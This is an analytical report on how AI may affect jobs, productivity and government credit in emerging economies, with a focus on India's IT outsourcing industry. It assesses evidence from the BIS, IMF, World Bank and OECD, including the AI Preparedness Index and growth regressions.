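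An older study separates cause and effect better, though it concerns an earlier kind of AI. *AI and Services-Led Growth*, by Copestake, Marczinek and colleagues, used advertisements from India's largest jobs website between 2010 and 2019 to compare workplaces that were more and less exposed to new AI inventions. One Indian office's difficulties do not cause those inventions, so a local slump is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of AI. Workplaces that sought more AI skills advertised fewer other jobs and offered lower pay, especially to managers and professionals. Experienced staff were vulnerable even then, which fits the recent cuts at TCS.

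Gambacorta and colleagues write in their BIS bulletin that early evidence points to negative effects in Indian outsourcing, and they cite "Singh (2025)". This citation should carry little weight because their reference list has no such entry, so a reader cannot learn from the bulletin what Singh measured or how.

### New graduates and total employment

"Not yet clearly visible" fairly describes AI's effect on India's total employment, but even large job losses in IT services would barely change that total, because the industry employs roughly 1 per cent of the country's workers. A tenth of the industry's jobs is 600,000, while Pokharna says 8 to 10 million people enter the workforce each year. A World Bank official said slightly over 4 per cent of Indian jobs are at risk from AI, according to Times of Oman's *Only 4% of Indian jobs at risk from AI disruption* (2026).

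A productivity gain would be almost as hard to see in India's GDP. If AI made the whole industry 5 per cent more productive in one year, GDP would rise by about 0.35 per cent. The Daily Pioneer reports that Moody's expects the economy to grow by 7 per cent in the year to March 2027.

The phrase is too reassuring about people looking for their first job. Kay reports that technology vacancies in June 2026 were 17 per cent lower than a year earlier and the lowest in 28 months. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) summed up a World Bank report in the headline that AI has not taken jobs but the first rung of the career ladder has slipped. Unemployment is 11.2 per cent among graduates and 3.1 per cent overall, but this gap is weak evidence of AI's effect because young Indians already struggled to find suitable work before AI arrived.

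The market for new entrants is therefore visibly weaker, but it is unclear how much of this is due to AI. The intakes at TCS and Infosys are also evidence against the idea that AI has already made graduates unnecessary. There is a stronger case that AI is displacing the experienced testers and maintenance engineers whom companies are not replacing. According to BNP Paribas, the companies expect demand to recover in the year to March 2028 as large contracts begin. If revenue recovers but the number of experienced staff keeps falling, weak demand will no longer explain the job losses.

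## Computing power, digital infrastructure and skills

India and the Philippines have large companies that already use AI in their work for foreign clients. Most emerging markets have few such companies. The Daily Pioneer paraphrased Moody's as saying that these markets are limited by computing capacity, digital infrastructure and skills.

Computing capacity, or compute, is the processing power that companies use to train and run AI models, mostly supplied by specialised chips in data centres. Digital infrastructure means the electricity, networks and devices that connect people to those models. Skills range from reading a chatbot's answer to designing a new model. How much each matters depends on what a country wants to do with AI.

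| Activity | Example | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | A company builds a general-purpose model from a huge collection of text | Thousands of specialised chips, reliable power, expert researchers |
| Adapting a model | A start-up gives an existing model extra training on crop diseases | A few rented chips, local data, good programmers |
| Running a model | A model drafts a reply to a customer | A little chip time for every reply, at home or abroad |
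| Reaching a model | A call-centre agent sends the customer's question to the model | Electricity, a phone or computer, usually an internet connection |
| Reorganising work | A call centre gives simple questions to software and trains its agents for hard ones | Capable managers, trained staff |

A country that trains no models can therefore still use AI widely, but its companies may gain little if they buy the tools and change nothing else. The World Bank compares this with electric power, which factories could not get the full benefit of until they had redesigned their layouts.

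### Who has the computing power

A few companies own most of the expensive equipment. The World Bank projects that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will together invest $775 billion in 2026, about 1.6 times the GDP of the Philippines. The hardware in Colossus, a supercomputer owned by the American company xAI, had cost an estimated $7 billion by June 2025, and the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers was nearly doubling every year. The World Bank lists 17 leading publicly traded AI companies, of which 13 are based in the United States or China. The other four make chips or chipmaking machines.

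The location of a company's headquarters does not show where its data centres are. According to the World Bank, developing countries now receive about 40 per cent of new foreign investment projects in data centres, but this share overstates how evenly computing power is spread. It counts each project once, whatever its size, and excludes the data centres that American companies build in the United States.

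Developing countries, led by China, Mexico and Malaysia, supply about half of world exports of the products that go into AI systems, but making this equipment doesn't give a country the use of it. A Mexican factory that assembles servers for a data centre in Texas earns export income, but Mexican software companies still have to rent time on those servers like anyone else.

### Owning data centres and renting capacity abroad

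Rented computing power is enough for most office work. A call centre in Manila can send a question to a model in Singapore or the United States and pay only for the answer. Processing a million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, with a model as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT cost about $20 in late 2022 and $0.07 by late 2024. If a support chat uses 10,000 tokens, its cost fell from 20 cents to less than a tenth of a cent. The newest models cost more, and AI agents that work through many steps use far more tokens, but the computing for a simple chat now costs very little compared with a call-centre worker's wage.

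Owning AI servers pays off only if they are used enough. Suppose a server costs $350,000 and lasts four years. If it runs day and night, it costs about $10 an hour before electricity and staff. If it runs a quarter of the time, each hour of use costs $40. A company that can rent a similar server for $25 an hour should buy one only if it expects to use it more than 40 per cent of the time. Large cloud companies keep their servers in use by serving customers from many countries, which is difficult for a small national data centre.

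For most uses, the distance to a data centre matters less than price. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so sending a question to a data centre 10,000 kilometres away and receiving the answer adds at least a tenth of a second. This delay is not noticeable when waiting for a draft email, but in a spoken conversation it adds to the time the model takes to generate a reply, so a nearby data centre is more useful for voice calls. The World Bank thinks faster responses justify private data centres in larger middle-income countries, where enough customers could share them.

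Laws that restrict sending data abroad can make local computing capacity essential. If a country forbids hospitals to send patient records abroad, they cannot process those records in a foreign data centre. They need a local cloud provider or their own computers with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, adapt and run. In 2025, Moody's cited such laws as one reason it expected more data centres in South-East Asia.

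Governments also worry that a foreign supplier, or the supplier's government, could cut off access. A local data centre gives them only partial protection because it still depends on foreign chips, and it may raise electricity prices for everyone else. Buying from several countries spreads the risk, but the parts may not work well together. The World Bank prefers open models running on computers that neighbouring countries share, and the African Union has already helped finance regional data centres. India instead offers start-ups and researchers cheaper computing time through a public programme.

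The press paraphrase of Moody's refers to "access" to computing capacity, which includes rented capacity. On that reading, "inadequate" is too strong for companies that want help with emails, customer questions or ordinary code, as long as they can pay and have a good connection. The word better describes access for companies that want to train large models or whose data cannot leave the country.

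### Electricity, phones and languages

In the poorest places, the lack of basic infrastructure is the harder obstacle. The World Bank reports that in 2024, 32 per cent of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity and 68 per cent had no consistent internet access. These figures are a poor guide to conditions in Malaysia or Poland. Reliability also matters. In Mali, a more reliable phone app more than doubled the chance that community health workers would complete their minimum number of home visits.

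Many people in poorer countries own a basic mobile phone but no smartphone, so they can use AI services by voice call or text message but not through an app. Price is also a barrier for people who do have smartphones. A $20 monthly subscription is 0.5 per cent of a $4,000 monthly salary, but 5 per cent of a $400 salary. In a World Bank survey of companies in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, those not using AI most often said that they knew too little about it or found it too expensive.

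AI also works less well in some languages than in others, because a few languages dominate the training text. Extra training can help. SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages, sometimes outperforms the largest global models in those languages, and a smaller adapted model did better at detecting hate speech on Nigerian Twitter. Weaker performance in some languages is a minor problem for Philippine agents who answer American customers in English, but it matters more for farmers or shopkeepers who speak only a regional language. It could therefore hold back the domestic economy even while the export industry does well.

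Translation cannot fix every mismatch between an AI tool and local conditions. One tool that screens people with diabetes for eye disease rejected more than 20 per cent of nurses' photographs because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images. In Nigeria, a medical tool trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. Fixing such errors takes local data and people who know both the software and the work.

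### The emigration of AI workers

A call-centre agent can learn to use an AI assistant with some training. Adapting a model takes experienced programmers, and building a new one takes researchers whom companies all over the world compete to hire. In *Online annex for BIS Bulletin no 121*, Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues compare what people report on LinkedIn and find that AI skills are comparatively common in India, Brazil and Türkiye. But relative to its number of LinkedIn members, India had the largest net loss of AI-skilled workers in 2023 among the 22 economies they compare.

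The World Bank has figures for a narrower group of 658,000 people with a strong record in AI research or invention. Between 2011 and 2024, India lost a net average of 200 of them a month, while the United States gained 197. None of the other 19 countries in the comparison, which excludes China, lost more than 19 a month. India's loss is about 2,400 people a year, or almost 5 per cent of the 50,460 living there in 2025.

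This loss probably hurts India's attempts to build its own models more than it hurts outsourcing, which needs large numbers of competent engineers and agents rather than a few hundred leading researchers. Migration figures also exclude what emigrants send back, such as contracts, investment and experience. Some emerging markets gain AI workers. In 2025, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had some of the world's highest net inflows of these workers relative to their LinkedIn membership.

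### The AI Preparedness Index

The IMF combines infrastructure, skills and other conditions into a single score between 0 and 1, the AI Preparedness Index (AIPI). According to the IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, a note on its method, the index covers 174 countries and uses data from eight institutions. It has four equally weighted parts:

- **Digital infrastructure** includes internet use, broadband and mobile subscriptions, the cost of internet access, online payments and public services online.
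- **Human capital and labour market policies** covers schooling, digital skills, science graduates, retraining, social protection and how easily workers move between regions.
- **Innovation and economic integration** covers research spending, scientific papers and patents, bank credit, and openness to trade and investment.
- **Regulation and ethics** covers the quality of government and how well the law adapts to digital business.

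The IMF first converts every indicator to the same scale:

Score = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

A country with 20 broadband subscriptions per 100 people scores 0.4 if the lowest and highest figures in the world are 0 and 50. The IMF averages the scores within each part, then averages the four parts. Scores are relative to the best and worst countries, so a country's score can fall even when its broadband improves, if the leading country improves more.

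*Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 medians for 29 advanced and 27 emerging and developing economies. It shows each part as its contribution to the total, so a part can contribute at most 0.25.

| | Advanced economies | Emerging and developing economies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
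| Human capital and labour market policies | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Innovation and economic integration | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Regulation and ethics | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Whole index | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.17 |

The largest gap is in regulation and ethics, which the press reports on Moody's outlook for 2027 don't mention. Infrastructure and skills together account for only about two-fifths of the total gap.

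Scores for the emerging and developing group run from 0.35 in Nepal to 0.80 in Singapore. Singapore widens that range considerably. The BIS counts it as an emerging market, but it is one of the richest places in the world and the IMF counts it as an advanced economy. Even without Singapore, the scores of emerging and advanced economies overlap. According to NDTV's *International Monetary Fund Maps 174 Countries' Artificial Intelligence Readiness*, China scores 0.63, higher than Croatia and Greece at 0.58. India scores 0.49, below the median for emerging economies.

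The AIPI does not measure computing power. It has no indicators for AI chips, data centres, access to cloud services or electricity. The closest indicator is the number of secure internet servers, most of which are ordinary web servers. The IMF also counts fixed telephone lines and the reliability of the post, the latter because it reasons that good postal services depend on logistics and digital technology. Taiwan, which leads the world in making advanced chips, has no overall score because too much of its infrastructure data is missing. The AIPI can therefore help test what Moody's said about infrastructure and skills, but not about computing power.

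The weights are also odd. Digital infrastructure has ten indicators, so each counts for about a fortieth of the index. Regulation has only two entries, one of them from a survey of opinions on how well the law adapts to digital business. If the two count equally, that survey makes up an eighth of the index, five times as much as broadband subscriptions. The IMF advises against using the scores to rank countries, partly because several indicators rest on opinion.

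The 2023 edition appears to be the latest. The IMF's most recent revision, in December 2024, only removed scores for countries with too little data. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues still used the 2023 scores in 2026, in *Online annex*, a supplement to a later BIS bulletin. Schooling and the quality of government change slowly, so their scores are probably still a fair guide. Internet access and digital skills may have changed more.

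### Preparedness and actual use

AI use differs much more between rich and poor countries than their AIPI scores might suggest. The World Bank reports that by April 2025, nearly 25 per cent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 5.8 per cent in upper-middle-income and 4.7 per cent in lower-middle-income countries. The high-income figure is more than four times the upper-middle-income one, while the median AIPI score is only about a third higher in advanced economies than in emerging ones. This comparison is rough, because a score and a percentage of users aren't directly comparable and the country groups differ.

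The figures leave out people who are not online, so the gap for whole populations is wider. But they cover only one company's product and are more than a year and a half old. The World Bank also found that over half the users of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini in 2025 were in developing countries, where about five in six of the world's people live. If exactly half the users lived there, a person in a rich country would be about five times as likely to use one of these services as a person in a developing country.

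The gap looks much smaller among companies. In the six developing countries in the World Bank's survey, about a fifth of firms with five to 19 employees use AI chatbots, compared with a quarter of such firms in the United States. The survey covers only formal businesses with at least five employees, so it misses the self-employed. It also makes no distinction between a firm whose manager occasionally asks a chatbot to write a letter and one that has rebuilt its customer service around a chatbot. The World Bank finds wider gaps for more complex uses.

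Differences between companies can matter as much as differences between countries. Companies with better managers, higher productivity and a record of innovation are much more likely to adopt AI. A large IT company in Bengaluru can pay for a dedicated internet line and backup power, and it doesn't depend on the quality of the average Indian school. In 2025 India had more AI-related activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, than any advanced economy in the World Bank's comparison except the United States. India's huge population explains part of that. Even so, its national score of 0.49 is a poor guide to the outsourcing industry, though a better one to how far AI might spread beyond it.

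### Whether poorer countries can skip steps

Some economists think poorer countries can benefit from AI without first closing most of these gaps. "They do not need large models or big data centers to reap its benefits," said Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, as quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026). Companies have already paid to develop the models, and some let anyone download them for free. A programmer can adapt one to a local problem, and people can use it from phones they already own.

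Some AI services already work with a weak internet connection or none. Nuru, an app that can run offline on a phone, was better than agricultural advisers at diagnosing diseased leaves. In Ghana, a mathematics tutor called Rori works by text message on basic phones and weak networks. Pupils who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly an extra year of learning, at a cost of about $5 each. In Sierra Leone, teachers increasingly used an AI assistant on WhatsApp instead of searching the web, partly because it was cheaper.

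Sceptics reply that access to a good model is not enough. ICTworks, a website about technology in development, uses the AIPI to make this case. A phone needs charging, and a chatbot's written advice is no use to someone who can't read it. In sub-Saharan Africa, 89 per cent of ten-year-olds cannot understand a simple text. Voice calls reduce the need to read, but users still have to judge the advice. In the Kenyan trial of a business adviser on WhatsApp, entrepreneurs who were already doing badly ended up worse off.

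The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Poorer countries can skip building their own chips, huge data centres and leading models, just as many of them adopted mobile phones without first laying telephone lines to every house. They still need electricity, some form of connection and basic education. The World Bank made its own optimism conditional on governments closing the gaps in power, connectivity, skills and the quality of institutions.

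The shortcut also suits some work better than others. Nuru and Rori each do one narrow task and can work with a slow or broken connection. A company that handles claims for an American insurer needs secure systems, a fast connection all day and enough computing power for thousands of conversations at once. An open-weight model is free to download, but someone still has to pay for the chips and electricity it uses to answer each question.

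The supply of free models is also uncertain. More than half of the foundation models (general models that developers can adapt to many tasks) released between 2018 and 2024 came with some form of open licence, but the open share of the most notable new models has been falling since 2020. If companies stopped releasing open models, countries could keep using the ones they had already downloaded, but these would fall further behind the models that richer competitors rent.

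## Whether readiness explains which countries gain

Moody's suggested that access to computing power, infrastructure and skills could increasingly determine how much emerging markets gain from AI. If so, a well-prepared country should gain more than a poorly prepared one with the same industries. The industries need to be similar for a fair comparison because AI can do far more for a bank than for a mine. A country with large finance and software industries may gain more than one that depends on farming and mining, even if both have equally good broadband and schools.

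Economists at the BIS found an effect of preparedness in growth figures, but the estimate is imprecise and comes from a single year. They also estimated that advanced economies would gain more than emerging ones, but that result depends on what countries produce, not on how prepared they are.

### The BIS test of industry growth

In their December 2025 working paper, Gambacorta and colleagues compared 16 industries in 56 economies (29 advanced and 27 emerging or developing). They calculated how fast each industry's real value added (its output minus what it buys from other industries, adjusted for inflation) grew from 2022 to 2023. They then tested whether industries more exposed to AI grew faster in countries with higher scores on the AI Preparedness Index (AIPI).

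The method comes from a 1998 study by the economists Rajan and Zingales, who examined whether industries that need a lot of outside finance grow faster in countries with well-developed financial markets. The BIS economists replaced the need for finance with exposure to AI, and financial development with preparedness. In words, their equation is:

Growth of an industry in a country = β × (country's preparedness × industry's exposure) + γ × industry's share of the economy in 2022 + industry effect + country effect + error

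In symbols, with c for the country and j for the industry:

g(c,j) = β × P(c) × E(j) + γ × S(c,j) + λ(j) + τ(c) + ε(c,j)

The industry effect, λ, removes anything that made an industry grow faster or slower everywhere, such as the recovery of tourism after the pandemic. The country effect, τ, removes anything that raised or lowered growth in all of a country's industries, such as a recession. This leaves the gap in growth between exposed and less exposed industries within each country. If β is positive, that gap is wider in better-prepared countries.

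The estimate of β was 2.905 without industry effects and 3.043 with them. The exposure score is 5.695 for an industry near the bottom of the range (the 10th percentile) and 6.351 for one near the top (the 90th). The main result follows from these numbers:

2.905 × (6.351 − 5.695) ≈ 1.9

When preparedness is one standard deviation higher, growth in the highly exposed industry therefore rises by about 2 percentage points more than growth in the little-exposed one. A standard deviation measures how much countries typically differ, and here it is a little over 0.1 on the AIPI, roughly the gap between India (0.49) and Poland (0.60).

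The estimate is imprecise, as its standard error implies a 95 per cent range from about 0.2 to 3.8 points. Preparedness also explains very little of the variation in growth. Adding it to the equation raised the share explained from 15.7 to 16.0 per cent.

Gambacorta and colleagues also tested the four parts of the AIPI separately. A digital infrastructure score one standard deviation higher is associated with a growth difference of about 1.9 points, compared with 1.7 for skills and labour policies. Regulation and ethics has the largest estimate, at 2.0, and the strongest statistical support. But the estimates are too close to rank the parts, and countries that do well on one tend to do well on the others. The paper therefore gives no reason to single out infrastructure and skills, as Moody's did. It also does not test computing power, which the AIPI leaves out.

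### Why only the difference has a meaning

The working paper also multiplies β by each exposure score separately, which gives figures that depend on where the exposure scale starts. On that calculation, one standard deviation more preparedness adds 16.5 points to growth in the little-exposed industry and 18.5 points in the highly exposed one. Better broadband and schools do not make any country's farms or banks grow 16 points faster. Subtracting 5 from every exposure score would change the figures to 2.0 and 3.9 points, but the difference would still be 1.9.

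The country effect is another reason to ignore the levels. Each country has only one preparedness value, so the country effect absorbs any boost that preparedness gives to all industries equally. The invented figures below match the BIS result exactly if the two countries' preparedness differs by one standard deviation.

| | Highly exposed industry | Little-exposed industry | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
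| Better-prepared country | 5% | 1% | 4 points |
| Less prepared country | 7% | 5% | 2 points |

The difference between the two industries' growth rates is 2 points larger in the better-prepared country, yet both industries grow faster in the other one. The regression is evidence about which industries do relatively well within a country. It does not show whether the country as a whole gains more, which is what Moody's statement is about.

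### Where the gap between rich and emerging economies comes from

To get figures for whole countries, Gambacorta and colleagues ran a simulation. They raised every country's preparedness by one standard deviation, calculated the effect on each industry and averaged the results according to each industry's share of the economy. They then subtracted the result for Cambodia, the country with the smallest gain. This removes the arbitrary starting point of the exposure scale:

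Simulated gain = β × (country's average exposure − Cambodia's average exposure)

The average gain is 0.6 percentage points of growth in advanced economies and about 0.4 in emerging and developing ones. Gambacorta and colleagues give 0.45 for emerging markets in their February 2026 BIS bulletin because they leave out four poorer countries (Bangladesh, Cambodia, Kyrgyzstan and Nepal). All of these figures are gains relative to Cambodia's, not forecasts of total growth from AI. If Cambodia gained half a point, for example, advanced economies would gain 1.1.

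The gap between 0.6 and 0.4 comes entirely from industry mix, not from differences in preparedness, because every country receives the same rise in it. If a country moved 10 per cent of its output from a little-exposed industry to a highly exposed one, the same rise in preparedness would add about 0.2 points more to its growth (0.10 × 2), as much as the whole gap between the two groups.

Countries that are better prepared for AI do not always gain more from it. China's AIPI score is more than 0.1 higher than those of Brazil and the Philippines, but its simulated gain is smaller than theirs in the annex by Gambacorta and colleagues. Norway is one of the best-prepared countries in the world but has the smallest gain among the advanced economies shown individually, largely because of its mining sector, which includes oil and gas. Luxembourg and Hong Kong, which have large financial industries,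 gain the most.

The BIS has explained the result in different ways. In a summary on its website, Gambacorta and colleagues attribute the smaller gains in emerging markets partly to lower preparedness, and the bulletin calls preparedness a key determinant of overall gains. In a later BIS annex, Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the stronger effects in advanced economies largely to those economies' mix of industries. This explanation is closer to what the simulation did.

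### Reasons to doubt the regression

2023 was very early for AI to change the growth of whole industries, since it was the first year after ChatGPT's release. The typical advanced economy scores 0.17 higher on the AIPI than the typical emerging one, a difference of about one and a half standard deviations. If the BIS estimate measures the effect of AI, then within a year AI made the growth gap between highly exposed and little-exposed industries about 3 points wider in rich countries than in emerging ones.

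*AI Meets Trade*, a later OECD study (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), has figures that suggest how much AI use this would have taken. It uses the 30 per cent gain per task from the OECD's earlier work and counts about half of the tasks in finance and IT as exposed to AI. On these assumptions, another 20 per cent of firms in those industries would have had to bring AI fully into their work to raise output by 3 per cent (0.30 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.03). In 2024 only about 3 per cent of European firms and 4 per cent of American ones used AI in their core business. Adoption reached 25 per cent in some knowledge-intensive industries, so an effect of this size is possible but unlikely so soon.

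Later statements from officials also cast doubt on an early effect. In April 2026 the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said that macroeconomic data did not yet reflect AI adoption, according to Lokmat Times' *AI boom yet to lift global productivity* (2026). American figures are more encouraging. The Dallas Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, reported that productivity in the three industries most exposed to AI had grown by 3.7 per cent a year since early 2024, compared with 1.7 per cent in the rest of the economy. This supports the idea that exposure matters, but figures from one country cannot show whether preparedness does.

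Preparedness may also be a proxy for wealth. Rich countries score well on the AIPI, and they differ from poor ones in many other ways that could have helped their banks and software companies in 2023. Interest rates, for instance, rose sharply in many countries in 2022 and 2023, which may have affected banks in rich and poor countries differently. The BIS economists did allow for industrial robots, and the result hardly changed. But they had robot data for only seven industries, and they filled gaps using countries' income and internet use. The paper doesn't report a more useful check, which would be to run the same regression for a year before ChatGPT. If exposed industries already grew relatively faster in better-prepared countries then, AI could not be the reason.

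The paper applies US exposure scores to every country. Its "professional" industry combines lawyers and engineers with administrative and support services, which include call centres, so the same score covers very different work in New York and Manila. Gmyrek and colleagues found that people in poorer countries often do less analytical work than Americans with the same job title. This mismatch could produce the BIS result even if preparedness had no effect. If AI can do little for Nepali banks because their staff mostly handle cash, those banks will gain little from it however good the country's infrastructure is. In the regression, the small gain would wrongly appear to be an effect of Nepal's low AIPI score.

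Finally, the averages for emerging markets include wealthy Singapore and Hong Kong, whose large simulated gains raise the average above the typical member's gain. If the two had an average gain of 0.8 points, for example, the other 21 economies behind the 0.45 figure would average about 0.42. In July 2026 Aldasoro and colleagues published new estimates of 0.42 points for advanced economies and 0.24 for emerging ones. The emerging-market gain fell from about three-quarters of the advanced-economy gain to less than three-fifths. Part of the change may come from a new grouping of countries, because the accompanying bulletin counts Singapore and Korea as advanced.

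### Simulations of the longer run

Preparedness matters more in longer-term simulations. The BIS bulletin of February 2026 describes one by Cornelli and co-authors, from an unpublished paper covering 70 countries. They assume that AI raises TFP in the United States by 0.5 per cent a year for a decade, and they adjust the gain elsewhere for industry mix and preparedness. Output then rises by over 2 percentage points more in advanced economies than in emerging ones, or about 0.2 points a year.

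Cornelli and co-authors also simulated a world in which every country closes half of its preparedness gap with the United States. The difference in output then falls by more than half, to below 1 point, so preparedness matters more than industry mix in this simulation. But the link between preparedness and output is built into the simulation as an assumption, so the result is not independent evidence that the link exists.

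The IMF's version shows plainly how such an assumption works. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, calculate each region's productivity gain by scaling the American one:

Region's gain = US gain × (region's preparedness × region's exposure) ÷ (US preparedness × US exposure) × access to AI

Suppose an emerging market has a preparedness score of 0.50 and 42 per cent of its workers in highly exposed jobs, the IMF's figure for emerging markets, while an advanced economy scores 0.70 and has 60 per cent in such jobs. If both have full access to AI, the emerging market's productivity gain is half the advanced economy's, because 0.50 × 0.42 is 0.21 and 0.70 × 0.60 is 0.42. If the emerging market matched only the advanced economy's preparedness, its gain would be 70 per cent of the advanced economy's. If it matched only the share of exposed jobs instead, its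 gain would be 71 per cent. The two factors are about equally important here, but only because the formula multiplies them.

Cerutti and colleagues put these gains into a model of the world economy that also includes trade and investment. The table gives their results for the case where AI raises productivity strongly.

| Region | Preparedness | Rise in GDP after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.77 | 5.4% |
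| Other advanced economies | 0.73 | 4.7% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 0.68 | 4.4% |
| China | 0.64 | 3.5% |
| Emerging markets in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 0.50 | 3.2% |
| Emerging markets in Asia, and others including Russia | 0.50 | 3.0% |

When AI has a weaker effect on productivity, the gains are about a third as large, but the order is the same.

Two further scenarios come closest to what Moody's described. In one, low-income countries and emerging markets other than China have limited access to advanced chips and data, which halves their productivity gains. Their GDP then rises by about 1 percentage point less on average, but Cerutti and colleagues assumed the halving and did not measure it. In the other, each of these countries becomes as well prepared as the best in its group, so that India, for example, would match Malaysia. This narrows the gap with advanced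 economies, but much of it remains because each country's jobs and industries stay the same.

### Newer evidence on productivity and use

A more recent BIS paper, *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem of the single early year. It reports that countries with higher AIPI scores in 2023 had faster labour productivity growth over the following two years. However, the comparison covers only 19 economies, all of them rich, and doesn't separate the effect of preparedness from that of industry mix. Business investment also grew faster in better-prepared countries, so some of the extra output per worker may come from new equipment rather than better use of AI. Unemployment rates in these countries rose by 0.75 percentage points between 2023 and 2025, while rates in less prepared countries stayed flat. That could be an early sign that AI is displacing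 workers, but with so few countries it could equally reflect ordinary differences in their economies.

Data on AI use cover far more countries. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.91 across 112 countries between a country's rank in the use of OpenAI's products and its share of AI-exposed work. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Microsoft's figures for early 2026. When a country's average exposure is 0.10 higher, about 203 more people in every 1,000 of working age use AI. People seem to take up AI mainly where they can use it in their jobs.

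These correlations do not rule out preparedness as an explanation, because countries with many office jobs also tend to have good internet access and schools. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) partly separates the two. It finds that workers in exposed jobs in 35 European countries were more likely to use AI where digital technology was already common at work, where employers provided more training and where jobs involved more abstract tasks. This supports Moody's view that skills and infrastructure matter, though Europe is a poor guide to Indonesia or Nigeria.

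Language may matter too. Using records of how people use Anthropic's Claude, Fan and Nguyen (2026) found in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* that use broadens more slowly in countries where English is not an official language. India and the Philippines both have English as an official language, an advantage that their AIPI scores don't reflect.

The OECD study makes the strongest case that differences in adoption matter more than differences in industry mix. Filippucci and colleagues estimate that AI will add only about 0.1 points a year to labour productivity growth in the countries that gain least. If those countries adopted AI as widely as the United States, they would gain about 0.7 points, even with their present industries. In the BIS simulation, by contrast, industry mix explains the whole gap. The two results are compatible because the BIS economists gave every country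 the same rise in preparedness, whereas the OECD study lets adoption differ.

But the OECD study partly assumes Moody's claim that readiness explains which countries gain. Many emerging markets have no comparable survey of AI use by firms, so Filippucci and colleagues predicted it from digital infrastructure, skills and innovation. For India, they predicted that only 0.04 per cent of firms use AI intensively in their core business. Several smaller surveys suggest that adoption in India and China is about 50 per cent higher than in the United States, which would put it at about 9.3 per cent, more than 200 times the prediction for India. The surveys may overstate adoption if they mostly reached large or technologically advanced companies, but the prediction looks far too low for a country with India's software industry. The researchers mostly used the higher figure, which gives India and China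 gains of 0.4 to 1 point a year, compared with 0.05 to 0.25 for Indonesia and South Africa.

Trade could make AI adoption more important for India than for most emerging markets. A country that doesn't adopt AI can still buy cheaper goods and services from countries that do. In Latin American and central and eastern European members of the OECD, productivity gains abroad account for up to half of the total benefit. But AI also lets foreign competitors cut their prices, which most hurts countries that export services highly exposed to AI. Such services make up nearly 30 per cent of India's exports, so India has more to lose from slow adoption than a country that sells mainly oil or clothing.

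## From jobs and productivity to a government's credit

Moody's writes about AI and jobs because both affect whether governments can repay their debts. Governments repay them from taxes, which depend on how much people earn and spend. If AI makes workers more productive, tax revenue may rise and government debt may shrink relative to the economy. If AI puts them out of work, the government may collect less and spend more on support. In India and the Philippines, these effects are probably too small to notice in one year's budget, but over a decade they could add several per cent of GDP to the debt.

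### Taxes and social spending

In its January 2026 report on six risks to credit, Moody's Ratings used the United States to show how productivity gains could become a problem for a government. If output per hour rose by 1 per cent and companies used half of the gain to cut staff, they would need 0.5 per cent fewer workers, or about 800,000 people, and unemployment would rise from 4.4 per cent to almost 5 per cent. By the same arithmetic, if output per hour rose by 4 per cent and companies used three-quarters of the gain to cut staff, unemployment would rise above 7 per cent. The calculation leaves out any new jobs, so it shows the size of the disruption rather than the likely result.

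Fewer jobs and slower wage growth reduce revenue from income and consumption taxes. The government may also spend more on displaced workers, partly to prevent unrest, and borrow to cover the gap. Moody's expected this to affect the government's credit well before the workers found new jobs.

The tax loss depends on who gets the money that AI saves. Suppose an outsourcing company replaces staff who earned $1 million a year with foreign software that costs $400,000. The government used to collect $100,000 in income tax from the staff and $60,000 in consumption tax when they spent their pay. If clients keep paying the same price, the company's profit rises by $600,000, and a 25 per cent profit tax brings in $150,000, almost replacing the $160,000 lost. If clients take the whole saving through lower prices, the company's profit doesn't rise, and the government loses the full $160,000.

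Moody's made a similar point in a February 2026 research note, according to *Before AI gains materialize* (Bove, 2026). It warned that falling revenue from taxes on labour could offset or exceed AI's other tax gains. But it also cited IMF data suggesting that AI-powered digitalisation could help countries with weak tax enforcement collect up to 1.3 per cent of GDP more in tax. That is a large sum, though a government must first build the systems and be willing to use them against tax evaders.

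Fitch sees the danger to jobs and tax revenue "especially in developed markets", according to The Tribune's *AI driving credit risk, may threaten jobs and tax revenues*. This makes sense, because rich countries generally rely more on taxing wages and pay more in unemployment benefits. In poorer countries, displaced workers and their families bear more of the cost themselves. Outsourcing staff are an important exception for tax revenue, because they have formal jobs with recorded salaries. A claims clerk who becomes an informal taxi driver may stop paying income tax.

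Spending can also rise without new unemployment benefits. When Fitch affirmed India's rating in August 2026, it said protests over leaked medical exams might reflect young people's worries about jobs, which could create pressure for more spending, according to Gulf Times' *Fitch affirms India rating on robust growth, flags youth job risks* (2026). Fitch did not attribute those worries to AI, but a government under such pressure might hire more people or pay more subsidies whatever the cause.

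### The debt equation

Rating agencies usually compare a government's debt with GDP, because a larger economy can support more debt. The ratio changes from year to year as follows:

Next year's ratio = this year's ratio × (1 + interest rate) ÷ (1 + nominal growth) − primary surplus

Nominal growth is GDP growth including inflation. The primary surplus is government revenue minus non-interest spending, as a share of GDP. A primary deficit is a negative surplus and raises the ratio.

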